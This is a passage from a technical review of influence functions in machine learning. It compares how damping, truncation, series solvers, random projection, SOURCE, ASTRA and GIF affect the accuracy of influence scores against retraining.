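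The study compared influence scores with three references on a tenth of MNIST, using five networks. The Pearson correlation ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 for retraining from scratch, from −0.28 to 0.51 for retraining from a warm start, and from 0.81 to 0.99 for the PBRF. These figures are rough because each network had only 20 deletions, but the difference between the PBRF and retraining is too large to be sampling error. Ranks sometimes agreed less well. For LeNet, a small image network, the Spearman correlation with the PBRF was only 0.52.

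The linearisation and solver errors measure distances between outputs, so they are better evidence about the size of scores than these correlations. The errors are small, which suggests that a damped score is roughly the right size as an estimate of the PBRF, at least for networks like these.

The PBRF is also useful for cleaning data. Ranking MNIST examples by self-influence scores based on the PBRF put over 80% of the deliberately corrupted labels in the top 20% of the list.

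### Predictions that fade

Schioppa and colleagues examined five assumptions behind influence methods and concluded that four of them can be repaired.

1. The loss is convex, so each reweighting of the data has a single set of final parameters. The formula does not need this. If the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues, a slightly reweighted loss has a point of zero gradient near the old one, and the formula approximates its position.
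2. The Hessian is safe to invert. Where it isn't, one can hold the parameters fixed along the problematic directions.
3. The path taken during training does not matter. In fact retraining may never arrive at the nearby point, so a method has to follow the path.
4. The steps along the path contribute independently. TracIn, a method that adds up products of gradients from several stages of training, relies on this, but a change at one step alters every later step. The researchers derived the missing term.
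5. A small reweighting causes a proportionally small change in the final parameters.

The fifth assumption fails as training continues. If S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, the researchers proved that reweighting by ε separates the parameters of two runs by at most CεS(1 + e^(2AS)), where C and A are constants that depend on the loss. The actual separation could be much smaller than this bound, so they gave 16 training examples extra weight and continued training BERT and a ResNet, keeping the batch order and all other randomness fixed. The parameters separated exponentially, at a fast rate first and then at a slower one.

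They then tested whether influence scores could predict the resulting changes in loss. In each trial they picked 32 training examples and 16 test examples, reduced the weight of one training example at a time, and continued training from the same checkpoint. In BERT the correlation between scores and loss changes was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and stayed near zero. In the ResNet it was never high, and it declined steadily.

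This fading makes scores less reliable but doesn't obviously inflate them, since the score stays fixed while the real difference between the parameters grows. The practical advice is therefore to use influence functions to predict the effects of a short period of fine-tuning. When the researchers relabelled the 50 most influential examples for a wrong prediction and fine-tuned for up to 50 steps, they corrected BERT's mistakes much more often than with randomly chosen examples. For the ResNet, the success rate improved by only 2%.

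This finding appears to conflict with the tiny linearisation errors in the five-part decomposition, because the fifth assumption is itself a linear approximation. Schioppa and colleagues attribute linearisation error to the separation of the runs. The decomposition probably found such small errors because it measured them with the proximity penalty in place, which kept the parameters from separating. Both results support trusting influence scores only close to the trained model.

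### Sharp validation loss

These explanations all concern the predicted change in the parameters. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that for models trained on noisy data, the main error comes later, when the formula converts the parameter change into a change in loss. The formula extrapolates in a straight line from the slope of the query's loss at the trained parameters. If that loss is sharp, meaning it rises steeply a short distance from those parameters, the extrapolation can be badly wrong even when the parameter change is exact.

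A tangent line lies below a loss that curves upwards, so it underestimates rises in the loss and overestimates falls. Sharpness would therefore make scores too small for helpful examples, whose removal raises the query's loss, and too large in magnitude only for harmful examples, whose removal lowers it.

Ye and colleagues, however, define the error as the probability that a score has the wrong sign, rather than by size, and prove an upper bound on it that rises with the highest validation loss near the trained parameters. As motivation, they trained a classifier on a version of CIFAR-10 with many wrong labels and used influence scores to find the mislabelled images. Their success closely followed the model's validation accuracy, whether they estimated the parameter change with the inverse Hessian or with gradients alone. This suggests that sharpness may make the scores less reliable, but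 a model that has memorised wrong labels differs from an earlier version of itself in many ways besides sharpness.

To fix this, they tune the model on clean validation data until it reaches a flat minimum, then score examples with a second-order term for the loss change. They measured the result by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a mislabelled image ranks as more suspect than a correctly labelled one. On the tuned model, the standard formula reached 41.5%, worse than chance. Replacing only the loss-change term raised this to 95.9%, and also replacing the parameter-change term raised it to 96.5%.

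The tuning puts the standard formula at a disadvantage, so this result supports their diagnosis less strongly than it appears to. At a validation minimum the average validation gradient is close to zero, so a score proportional to it is too, and the researchers saw the scores of clean examples shrink this way. Without the tuning, and with the best checkpoint from training, the standard formula reached 79%. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) describes a related cause of under-scoring, in which influence vanishes as a model fits its training data more closely, even though changing the labels would still change its predictions.

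The new score is also always positive, so by Ye and colleagues' own definition of error it has the wrong sign for every harmful example. It may find wrong labels mainly because mislabelled images have large gradients in a model tuned on clean data. Ye and colleagues tested it on finding and correcting wrong labels, and on matching generated text and images to training examples of the same class. None of these tests involved retraining the model without an example, so it is unknown how accurately the score predicts the effect of doing so.

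## Truncating or damping the inverse Hessian

Because the influence formula multiplies each direction's term by 1/h, where h is the curvature, one nearly flat direction can dominate a score. The usual remedy is to replace 1/h with a function that stays bounded as h approaches zero. Such a function acts as a filter, because it leaves the terms from steep directions almost unchanged and shrinks the terms from flat ones. Three filters are common:

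- A hard cut multiplies by 1/h if h is above a threshold and by 0 if it is below.
- Damping multiplies by 1/(h + λ), which is never more than 1/λ.
- A Neumann series with step size α, stopped after K terms, multiplies by (1 − (1 − αh)ᴷ)/h, which is never more than αK if the curvature is not negative and α is small enough.

### A two-parameter example

Suppose a model has two parameters and its Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and 0.001. The training example and the query have the same gradient, 0.1 along the steep direction and 0.01 along the flat one. Leaving out the factor 1/n, the scores are:

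| Filter | Steep direction | Flat direction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0100 | 0.1000 | 0.110 |
| Hard cut at 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Damping of 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0091 | 0.0190 |
| Series with step 0.1 and 1,000 terms | 0.0100 | 0.0095 | 0.0195 |

The right score depends on how long the model trained. Suppose it trains by gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, and the gradient of the removed example stays constant. Removing the example then changes the query's loss by 0.0195 after 1,000 steps, 0.073 after 10,000 and 0.109 after 50,000, again leaving out the factor 1/n.

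For the model that stopped at 1,000 steps, the unfiltered score is more than five times too large, the hard cut gives about half the true effect, and damping is within 3% of it. The series is exactly right because it repeats the training run's calculation, with α as the learning rate and K as the number of steps. If training had converged, the unfiltered score of 0.110 would be right, the hard cut would give one eleventh of the true effect, and damping and the series would also be far too low.

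A filter can even cause over-scoring. Suppose the query's gradient along the flat direction is −0.01 instead of 0.01, so that the two terms have opposite signs. The unfiltered score is −0.090, and the hard cut gives +0.010. After 1,000 steps the true effect is about +0.0005, so the hard cut's score is about twenty times too large, because the cut removes the flat-direction term, which nearly cancels the other term at that point. After convergence the true effect is −0.090, so the cut makes a harmful example look helpful. A filter can't cause over-scoring in self-influence when the curvature is positive, because every term is then positive and the filter can only lower the total.

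### Cutting off the small eigenvalues

The Hessian of a large network has too many eigenvalues to compute them all, so a hard cut needs a method that finds only the largest. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* uses Arnoldi iteration, a method from 1951 that requires only products of the Hessian with vectors.

1. Start from a random vector of length 1, with one entry per parameter.
2. Multiply the latest vector by the Hessian, subtract the parts of the result that lie along earlier vectors, and rescale what is left to length 1. Repeat this about 200 times.
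3. Write down how the Hessian acts on these vectors as a matrix of about 200 × 200, and compute its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.
4. Keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, perhaps 10 to 100 of them.
5. Compute the components of the training and query gradients along each eigenvector kept. Multiply the two components, divide by the eigenvalue, and add up the results.

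Multiplying a vector by the Hessian stretches it most along the directions of highest curvature, so those directions dominate after repeated multiplication. The span of the resulting vectors therefore tends to contain the top eigenvectors, as *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) notes.

The first four steps happen once per model, and took 15 hours for the top 200 eigenvalues of an image model with 300 million parameters. Scoring is then fast. On a network with 800,000 parameters, finding mislabelled images took 1.9 seconds with 100 eigenvectors and 4,900 seconds with the iterative solver LiSSA.

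The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian correspond to the smallest eigenvalues of its inverse, so this choice of eigenvectors keeps the terms with the least weight in the formula. Yet when the researchers instead kept the flattest directions, those with the smallest Hessian eigenvalues, the results were worse.

One explanation is noise, since errors in the estimated Hessian do the most damage in flat directions. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* also argues that mistakes in flat directions matter little. Moving the parameters by ε along a direction with curvature h raises a quadratic loss by only ½hε² above its minimum. That is true for an error of fixed size, but a hard cut discards the whole predicted move, g/h, where g is the gradient along that direction. This leaves the loss g²/(2h) above its minimum, a gap that grows as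 h shrinks. In the two-parameter example, discarding the flat direction adds 0.05 to the loss and discarding the steep one adds only 0.005, so the noise argument is the better of the two.

The experiments used self-influence to find bad training data. One network had only 3,000 parameters, few enough to compute the exact Hessian, and 20% of its training images had random labels. With enough eigenvectors, the hard cut found the wrong labels better than the exact Hessian did, which the researchers attribute to near-zero eigenvalues in the exact matrix. In the network with 800,000 parameters, 100 eigenvectors did slightly worse than 100 random directions with no curvature information.

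Truncation worked much better on machine translation. The researchers scored 100 million German–English sentence pairs from the web, kept the 10% with the lowest self-influence, and trained a new model on them. The model reached 30.8 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, compared with 28.6 when they used random directions to choose the data and 17.8 when they trained on all the pairs. This shows that the scores can be used to find clean data, but not that they are the right size, because the researchers never compared them with the effect of removing an example.

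Arnoldi iteration selects eigenvalues by absolute value, so it does not remove negative ones. One fine-tuned image model had stopped at a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some directions. For that model, the researchers kept only the positive eigenvalues.

### Stopping a series early

For any number a between 0 and 2,

1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + (1 − a)³ + …

The Neumann series is the same sum with a matrix in place of a. To find H⁻¹v for a gradient v, one can start from x = 0 and repeat

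x ← x + α(v − Hx)

If x equals H⁻¹v, then Hx equals v and the correction is zero. Stopping after K repetitions gives the first K terms of the series. LiSSA, the solver Koh and Liang used, follows this rule but estimates Hx from a random batch of training data at each step. It can also average several runs to reduce the noise.

Each step multiplies the remaining error along a direction with curvature h by 1 − αh, so the error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1. The direction with the largest curvature therefore limits the step size α, because the error there grows if α exceeds 2/h. With α this small, the error shrinks very slowly in directions with little curvature. If α = 0.1 and h = 0.001, each step removes only 0.01% of the remaining error.

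A negative eigenvalue h makes the series diverge however small α is, because 1 − αh is then greater than 1. With h = −0.1 and α = 0.1, the error grows by 1% per step. The exact inverse would multiply the gradient component by −10, but after 1,000 steps the series multiplies it by about 210,000. The solver itself therefore causes severe over-scoring, which worsens with more steps. Using the Gauss-Newton Hessian or strong enough damping prevents this.

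When the series does converge, stopping it early amounts to extra damping. Wang and colleagues show that K steps of size α, applied to a matrix with damping λ, act roughly like a complete inversion with damping

λ + 1/(αK)

If λ is 0.0001 and the iteration stops after 1,000 steps of size 0.1, stopping early adds implicit damping of 0.01, so the total is about a hundred times λ. Two studies can therefore report the same λ but apply very different total damping if their step sizes or numbers of steps differ.

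The approximation is close. For small steps, damping shrinks every direction more than the truncated series does, but never by more than 23%. The gap is widest where the curvature plus λ is a little under 2/(αK).

### Taking the filter from the training run

If the right filter depends on how long the model trained, the training run should determine it. Bae and colleagues' method, SOURCE, does this by approximating unrolled differentiation. Unrolling treats the training run as one formula from the initial parameters to the final ones, and differentiates the result with respect to the weight on one example. It does not assume that training reached a minimum, or that there is only one. But it has to store the parameters at every step, and as of 2024, the largest exactly unrolled model that Bae and colleagues knew of had 300,000 parameters.

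SOURCE divides training into a few segments, usually three, and treats the average gradient, the curvature h and the learning rate η as constant within each. It calculates how far each segment moves the parameters along each direction, using the earlier formula for training that ends too soon. It then accounts for later training, since a later segment of K steps leaves only a share e^(−ηKh) of any earlier displacement. If the 1,000 steps in the two-parameter example are split into two segments of 500, the second segment leaves essentially none of the first segment's displacement in the steep direction and 95% of it in the flat direction.

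Splitting up the training run can also correct under-scoring. If a network has memorised an example by the end of training, the example's final gradient is close to zero, and so is its ordinary influence score. But the example may have had a large gradient early on and moved the parameters along flat directions, where the effect persists. SOURCE can capture that early effect because it uses gradients from several saved copies of the model instead of only the last.

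The optimiser Adam scales the steps of each parameter separately, so the equivalent damping for models trained with it also differs between parameters. The damping is weaker for parameters that Adam moves in larger steps. The usual single damping constant for the whole network therefore only roughly matches the training run.

Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE by retraining on random halves of the data. The table gives the LDS for a small network trained on FashionMNIST, using scores from a single model and scores averaged over ten training runs, except that TRAK combines its ten models in its own way.

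| Method | One model | Ten models |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence functions | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Faster SOURCE | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as influence functions here because it uses six checkpoints. The faster version first averages the parameters within each segment, which reduces this to about three times as much. With a single model, SOURCE had a higher LDS than the other methods on every task, and with ten models, on every task except CIFAR-10 image classification.

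The comparison puts influence functions at an unnecessary disadvantage because their damping constant was only 0.00000001. The network trained for about 1,920 steps with a learning rate of 0.03, which momentum raised to an effective rate of 0.3. The rule λ = 1/(ηT) then gives a damping constant of about 0.0017, more than 100,000 times larger. Some of SOURCE's advantage could therefore come simply from having a sensible filter. SOURCE with a single segment, which is close to a well-damped influence function, also did well, though more segments usually helped.

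Linear models give cleaner evidence that unfinished training is part of the problem, because they don't have many separate minima, as neural networks do. Bae and colleagues trained a linear regression and a logistic regression for only three epochs, or passes through the data. SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than influence functions did, and the gap narrowed as training went on. When they solved for the exact minimum instead, influence functions had a high LDS, even when only one example was removed.

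SOURCE still did best when training stopped early. In a test on FashionMNIST with random labels on 30% of the images and three epochs of training, influence functions did worse than TracIn, which they had beaten after longer training.

In another test, the researchers took 100 correctly classified test images, removed the training examples that each method ranked as most helpful to each image, and retrained. Removing the examples ranked highest by SOURCE caused more misclassifications than removing the same number ranked highest by other methods. This shows that SOURCE is good at finding the most helpful examples. In principle it should also correct the size of scores, because its filter limits how far the parameters can move, but neither this test nor the LDS measures whether it does.

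### Flat directions and accurate solvers

In their work on ASTRA, a more accurate way to compute inverse-Hessian-vector products, Wang and colleagues found that removing low-curvature directions lowers the LDS. ASTRA combines a Neumann series with EK-FAC, the layer-by-layer approximation that Grosse and colleagues used. EK-FAC is fast, but its simplifying assumptions leave an error that more computation can't remove. A Neumann series can reach any desired accuracy, but it may need thousands of steps.

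ASTRA starts from the EK-FAC answer and repeatedly corrects it:

x ← x + α (P + λI)⁻¹ (v − (G + λI)x)

Here G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian and P is EK-FAC's approximation of it. If P were exact, one step with α = 1 would give the answer. Because P is roughly right, dividing by it gives steep and flat directions similar scales, so they converge at similar speeds. Wang and colleagues used 200 steps in most experiments and 300 for GPT-2.

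ASTRA raised the LDS in almost every setting. The largest gain was for a ResNet-9, a convolutional image network, where averaging scores over several training runs gave an LDS of about 0.6, compared with 0.25 for influence functions with EK-FAC alone. EK-FAC needs additional assumptions for convolutional layers, which probably left more room for improvement.

This improvement is not evidence against damping, because both methods used the same damping constant for each network. Wang and colleagues took the constants from the SOURCE formula, which gave 0.014 for the ResNet-9. ASTRA solved the same damped problem as the other method, but more accurately. The result shows that an inaccurate solver can make influence functions look worse than they are.

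The experiment on low-curvature directions counts against hard cuts. It used small MNIST and FashionMNIST networks and lowered the damping from 0.0052 to 0.0001 to make the effect of flat directions visible, which exaggerates how much they matter at the usual setting. Still, a hard cut seems a poor description of training. It implies that the parameters never move along a flat direction, but a run with total learning rate ηT moves them by about ηTg/n. For these two networks ηT is about 576, so the right multiplier for a very flat direction is near 576, rather than the 0 given by a hard cut or the 10,000 given by damping of 0.0001.

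The evidence on stopping the series early is mixed. As the solver ran, the steep directions settled first, and the LDS kept rising while the flatter ones were still settling, so stopping then would have made the scores worse. But the plain series on MNIST used a step size of 0.1 and would need about 5,760 steps to match the filter of the training run. Before that point the series filters too strongly, and more steps should help, so the improvement does not show that running the series to completion is best. Running it past that point could make the flat terms too large again, perhaps without lowering the LDS.

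However, a few wildly inflated scores would probably lower the LDS. Wang and colleagues note that a single outlier can do this, because each subset's prediction is a sum of scores and the outlier dominates every sum that includes it. The high LDS with flat directions included is therefore some evidence against extreme over-scoring of a few examples, but not against general inflation across all of them.

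Cutting off flat directions helped to find wrong labels in *Scaling Up Influence Functions* but made predictions of retraining worse here. The difference between the two tasks can explain this. Finding wrong labels only requires mislabelled examples to have higher self-influence than clean ones, and the steep directions may be enough for that. Predicting the output of a retrained model requires roughly the right balance between all the terms.

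### Random projection

Another way to shrink the problem is to compress each gradient with a random matrix S, which turns millions of numbers into a few thousand. One then computes the score from the compressed gradients:

(Sq)ᵀ (SFSᵀ + λI)⁻¹ (Sg)

Here q and g are the query and training gradients, and F is a stand-in for the Hessian, such as the Gauss-Newton Hessian. The matrix to invert now has only m rows, where m is the number of dimensions kept. This also discards information, but it blends steep and flat directions instead of selecting by curvature as Arnoldi iteration does.

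People usually justify the compression with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which shows that random projections approximately preserve distances between points. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that this is not enough. The score depends on the inverse of F, and a projection that preserves distances well can still badly distort the inverse.

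They prove that, without damping, the projection preserves every score exactly if it keeps distinct all the directions in which F has curvature. Otherwise, there can be no guarantee that the scores are accurate to within a constant factor. The number of such directions is the rank of F, which in a large network is often close to the number of training examples, so an undamped projection may need about as many dimensions as there are examples.

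With damping, the requirement depends on the effective dimension instead:

d(λ) = Σ h / (h + λ)

Each direction adds nearly 1 to the effective dimension d(λ) if its curvature is well above λ, and nearly 0 if its curvature is well below λ. In the two-parameter example with damping of 0.01, the effective dimension is 0.99 + 0.09 = 1.08. Hu and colleagues prove that a projection of size proportional to d(λ)/ε² is enough for an error of ε, and that for some matrices a standard Gaussian projection needs at least that size.

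The theorem measures that error relative to √(ab), where a and b are the undamped self-influences of the training example and the query. In the two-parameter example, both are 0.110, but the damped score is only 0.0190. An error of ε = 0.1 would therefore allow the projected score to be off by 0.011, more than half the damped score. The guarantee is thus weakest where damping has reduced a score the most.

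The same measure helps to resolve an apparent conflict. Hu and colleagues conclude that it is safe to discard low-curvature directions when damping is used, and they note that this contrasts with Wang and colleagues' finding. In the two-parameter example, discarding the flat direction nearly halves the damped score, from 0.0190 to 0.0099, but the error is only about 8% on the theorem's scale. The two studies also have different targets, since Hu and colleagues ask how close the projected score is to the damped score, while Wang and colleagues ask how well the scores predict retraining.

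Random projection can also give an example a nonzero score when its exact score is zero. A query's gradient may have a component orthogonal to every training gradient. If F is built from the training gradients, this component does not affect the exact score, but projection mixes it with the rest of the gradient, so it can affect the projected score. Hu and colleagues call this leakage and show that it shrinks roughly as 1/√m. Their upper bound on it is larger when damping is weak.

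They tested the theory on three models, each with 5,000 training examples: a logistic regression and a small network on MNIST, and a ResNet-9 on two classes from CIFAR-10. The projection error began to fall once m was around the effective dimension. Stronger damping made the projected scores more faithful to the unprojected ones, but LDS was usually highest at an intermediate value. With very strong damping, 1/(h + λ) is almost the same in every direction, so the score loses its information about curvature.

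This leads to a two-step procedure. The first step uses a large projection to find the damping constant that gives the best LDS on a validation set. The second keeps that constant and uses a projection dimension of about 10 to 100 times the effective dimension. Calculating the LDS requires retrained models, which take extra compute, and the selected constant may not give scores of the right size.

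### Why projection shrinks TRAK scores

TRAK uses random projection without damping. In the simulation described earlier, Tong and colleagues found that TRAK's linear approximation made scores too large and its projection made them smaller. Their theory explains both effects for models with fewer parameters than training examples. The error from the linear approximation is of the same order as the influence itself, so it does not become negligible as the dataset grows. The formula that TRAK's full version then uses to estimate the leave-one-out effect adds very little error.

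If the projection keeps k of the model's d dimensions, an example's score on an identical query shrinks to about k/d of its original size, while typical scores on an unrelated query shrink only to about √(k/d). Roughly, this is because an identical query gives terms that are all positive, so their sum is proportional to the number of dimensions. An unrelated query gives terms with mixed signs, and a sum of terms with random signs grows only as the square root of their number.

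Keeping 1% of the dimensions would thus make the strong scores about 100 times smaller and the weak ones only 10 times smaller. Because the scores shrink unevenly, multiplying every projected score by a single constant cannot restore the true sizes. In the 200-parameter simulation, the low end of the identical-query scores was 1.42 times the high end of the unrelated ones when k was three-quarters of d. When k was a quarter of d, the ratio was 0.89, so the two groups already overlapped.

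Practical uses of TRAK mostly fall outside this theory, since modern networks usually have more parameters than training examples. The result of Hu and colleagues is more relevant to these uses. In the FashionMNIST experiment that compared TRAK with SOURCE, the training set had about 6,100 images, and TRAK projected their gradients to 4,096 dimensions. If those gradients were all independent, an undamped projection would have needed at least 6,100 dimensions for any guarantee. TRAK's LDS of 0.08 from a single model is consistent with the projection being too small, but the experiment did not vary the projection size or the damping to test this explanation.

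## Updating only part of the network

Filters and projections let every parameter move but limit how far. Another kind of truncation lets only some parameters move and holds the rest at their trained values. This saves computation and can prevent some of the long moves along low-curvature directions that inflate scores. Lyu and colleagues developed one version, generalized influence functions (GIF), first posted in 2023. For language models, people routinely use a cruder version, computing scores from the gradients of only a few layers because gradients for billions of parameters take too much memory and time.

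### Letting a subset move

Suppose we want to remove a group of examples. Let g be the sum of their gradients divided by n, and let H be the Hessian of the loss on the examples that remain. If that loss is quadratic and training had converged, retraining changes the parameters by the Δ that satisfies HΔ = g, because the gradients of the remaining examples then sum to zero. With p parameters, this is p equations in p unknowns.

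GIF changes the problem in three steps.

1. Choose a set J of k parameters that may move, and fix the others.
2. Keep only the k columns of H that belong to J, and call the result H_J. Each column lists how the gradients of all p parameters, including the fixed ones, change when one chosen parameter moves.
3. There are now p equations but only k unknowns, so usually no update satisfies them all. Find the one that comes closest by least squares:

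Δ_J = the Δ that minimises ‖g − H_J Δ‖² = (H_Jᵀ H_J)⁻¹ H_Jᵀ g

If J contains every parameter, this is the ordinary H⁻¹g.

Projection and freezing are two simpler ways to restrict the update. Projection computes the full update H⁻¹g and then discards the entries for the fixed parameters. Freezing keeps only the rows and columns of H for the chosen parameters and solves the resulting smaller system exactly.

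Suppose a model has two parameters and its Hessian has rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), so its eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1. Let g be (1, 0), and suppose only the first parameter can move.

| Method | Move of first parameter | Move of second parameter | Length of leftover gradient | Change in remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full update | 5.26 | −4.74 | 0 | −2.63 |
| Projection | 5.26 | 0 | 6.37 | +8.59 |
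| Freezing | 1.00 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.50 |
| GIF | 0.55 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.40 |

The full update is a long move along the flat direction, where the effects of the two parameters nearly cancel. Projection keeps the change to the first parameter but drops the change to the second that would offset it, which makes the model much worse. Freezing the second parameter gives the lowest loss that the first can reach alone. GIF gives a slightly higher loss than freezing but leaves a smaller gradient over both parameters. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that no update of the same parameters can reach a lower loss than the exact restricted minimum, so the case for GIF over freezing has to come from experiments.

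In this example, the self-influence score without the factor 1/n equals the change in the first parameter. It is 5.26 with the full update, 1 with freezing and 0.55 with GIF. If the loss is quadratic and retraining converges, 5.26 is correct and the restricted scores are roughly five and ten times too low. If training stops early or the loss steepens, a restricted score may be more accurate, but only by chance, because the formula does not depend on how long the model trained.

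Least squares can even give self-influence the wrong sign. With g = (0.5, −1), GIF moves the first parameter by −0.22, which gives a self-influence of −0.11 instead of the correct 11.3. The GIF paper has a theorem about how much the loss on the removed data rises, but it excludes this case by assuming that the update and g point in broadly the same direction.

### The error bound

Theorem 1 of the GIF paper limits how far an output f of the edited model can be from the same output after retraining:

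|f(retrained) − f(edited)| ≤ (C_f / σ) · [ ½ C_H ‖Δ_J‖² + ρ(J) ]

C_f is the fastest rate at which the output can change as the parameters move, C_H is the fastest rate at which the Hessian can change, and σ is the smallest curvature of the remaining loss.

The curvature term, the first in the brackets, grows with the square of the update's length, because a longer update reaches points where the Hessian differs more from its starting value. Avoiding low-curvature directions keeps the update short and this term small. The update's length is at most ‖g‖ divided by the smallest singular value of H_J, which is the shortest length H_J can give a vector of length 1. Dropping columns from H can raise this singular value but never lower it. In the two-parameter example, the smallest singular value is 0.1 for the whole Hessian and 1.35 for the single column.

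The second term is the residual, ρ(J) = ‖g − H_J Δ_J‖, the part of the gradient that the chosen parameters cannot balance. It grows as J leaves out more of the directions needed to match g. When every parameter can move, the residual is zero, so the restricted bound is tighter than the full one if

½ C_H ‖Δ_J‖² + ρ(J) < ½ C_H ‖H⁻¹g‖²

In the example, this requires C_H to be above about 0.027. If the Hessian is constant, the full update is exact, so restricting it can only make it less accurate.

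The condition compares two upper bounds on the error, and the method with the lower bound can still have the larger error. The theorem also assumes local strong convexity, meaning that the remaining loss curves upwards by at least σ in every direction throughout a region containing the trained, edited and retrained parameters. Real networks violate this because their loss has directions with zero or negative curvature, and retraining from a new random start can end far outside any such region. Both bounds are divided by σ, so a nearly flat direction in the real loss weakens the guarantee even if the edit avoids that direction.

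Lyu and colleagues measured the terms in the bound for an MNIST network, leaving out the shared factor C_f/σ. The full method's curvature term was 1.095. The 10% of parameters they chose gave a total of 1.085, and a random 10% gave 1.214. After they deleted a class, accuracy on the other classes was 93.4% with the full method, 95.0% with the chosen parameters and 87.9% with the random ones. Smaller values went with higher accuracy, as the theorem would suggest, but a difference of less than 1% in the bound only weakly explains the gain over the full method. The researchers describe this as a consistency check that doesn't verify the assumptions.

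### Choosing the parameters

Trying every subset is impossible. The first version of the paper chose the parameters with the largest outputs or gradients on the data to be removed. The current selection rule, CAPS, divides the network into blocks, discards those whose curvature is too small for a stable solution, and ranks the rest by

S(B) = g_Bᵀ (C_B + λI)⁻¹ g_B

where g_B is the part of g in block B, C_B is a cheap estimate of the block's curvature, and λ is a small stabilising constant. This is essentially a self-influence score for the block. The paper credits the inverse curvature in this formula with suppressing flat blocks, but dividing by a small curvature raises S(B), so the protection must come from discarding flat blocks beforehand.

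The parameters GIF updates depend on the data being removed. That makes sense for one edit, but it complicates using GIF to score a whole training set, because two examples could get scores based on different parameters.

### Pseudo-LiSSA

Pseudo-LiSSA (p-LiSSA) avoids the divergence that negative eigenvalues cause in LiSSA. It solves the least-squares problem by repeating

x ← x + μ H_Jᵀ (g − H_J x)

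Convergence now depends on the matrix H_JᵀH_J, which has no negative eigenvalues. If the columns of H_J are linearly independent and the step size μ is small enough, the series converges to the GIF update without damping. Each step needs two Hessian-vector products instead of one.

When the solver estimates the Hessian from random batches, using the same batch for both products biases the result, because the average of a squared noisy quantity is larger than the square of its average. Lyu and colleagues prove that drawing two independent batches removes this bias.

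p-LiSSA converges more slowly than the ordinary series because multiplying by H_J twice squares its singular values. With a step size of 1, the ordinary series covers 63% of the distance to its answer in about 100 steps when the curvature is 0.01, while p-LiSSA takes about 10,000 steps when the singular value is 0.01. If p-LiSSA stops after 1,000 steps, it multiplies that component of the gradient by about 9.5 instead of 100, so a solver with no explicit damping can still filter flat directions heavily.

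When every parameter can change, p-LiSSA converges to the exact inverse, but this inverse still gives the terms from negative eigenvalues the wrong sign in the influence formula.

The paper reports a solver residual 9.6 times smaller than a competing method's. But it defines the residual differently for p-LiSSA than for the other solvers, so the ratio is not a like-for-like comparison of accuracy.

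### Deleting a class

In their main experiments, Lyu and colleagues tested unlearning on three image datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the house-number collection SVHN) and two text datasets (newsgroup posts and sentences from medical abstracts). For each, they trained a classifier, used GIF to delete a whole class by changing 10% of the parameters, and compared the result with a model retrained without that class. GIF improved accuracy by up to 2.12 percentage points and unlearning by up to 2.73 points over other influence methods. Its accuracy on the remaining classes was within half a point of retraining on four datasets and 3.1 points lower on MNIST.

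MNIST also had the largest residual relative to g, at about 75% of g's length, compared with 11% to 53% for the other four datasets. This fits the theorem's caveat about leaving out too much of the gradient. Among the other four, though, a larger relative residual did not reliably go with a larger gap.

An earlier version of the paper compared GIF with freezing and projection by using each to remove the ship class from a network trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on the other classes, which should stay high, and on ships, which should fall to zero.

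| Method | Other classes, 10% updated | Ships, 10% updated | Other classes, 50% updated | Ships, 50% updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIF | 86.4% | 0.4% | 76.6% | 5.0% |
| Freezing | 85.2% | 1.7% | 71.0% | 7.2% |
| Projection | 63.5% | 14.8% | 62.8% | 12.6% |

Retraining gave 91.3% and 0%. Projection did badly, as it did in the two-parameter example. GIF was only slightly better than freezing when 10% of the parameters were updated. Both did worse with 50%, which supports the idea that updating too many parameters does damage.

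A classifier can stop predicting a class if one bias in its output layer becomes very low, so deleting a class successfully does not necessarily mean that the edit resembles retraining. To test for this, the researchers added a small pattern to 30% of the MNIST training images and labelled them all "4". Changing 10% of the trained network's parameters raised accuracy on images with the pattern from 9.5% to 98.6%, which changing a single output bias could not have done. This was close to the 99.8% from retraining.

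None of these experiments tests the size of a score. In the current experiments, the researchers kept only the direction of the update, took a series of steps along it, and reported the step with the best result. An earlier experiment, which deleted the digit 8, instead multiplied the computed update by a constant chosen by trial and error. The constant was 150 when 5% of the parameters were updated and 28 when 50% were. These constants suggest that the computed updates were far too small, though an unconverged solver could be part of the reason.

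Unlearning a class also combines the effects of thousands of examples. Errors in their individual scores can cancel, so the update direction for the whole class could be good even if the scores rank its examples badly. These experiments are good evidence for GIF as an editing method, but they provide little evidence about how much a single image contributed to a prediction.

### Which layers to score

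Practical approximations usually treat the layers of a network separately, so the influence score is a sum with one contribution per layer. Computing the score from only a few layers omits the other contributions. This can only lower self-influence, but other scores can rise or fall because the contributions may have opposite signs. If fine-tuning froze the other layers, omitting them loses nothing because their weights couldn't change.

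For years people mostly computed influence from only the last layer. In 2022 Yeh, Taly and colleagues argued in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* that this makes scores too large because of a "cancellation effect". In their account, different examples pull a parameter strongly in opposite directions, so it barely changes but still adds a lot to every example's score.

They illustrate it with a model f(x) = w·x + b in which every training example has a feature of its own. The weights can fit all the examples, and the examples' gradients on the bias b cancel, so b stays at zero. Yet almost every example has a nonzero gradient on b, so b contributes to the score between almost any two examples. If training converges, this is over-scoring, because each weight adjusts to whatever b is, so removing one example changes no other prediction. If training stops early, it is less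 clear-cut, because the gradients on b no longer cancel without the removed example, and b does move.

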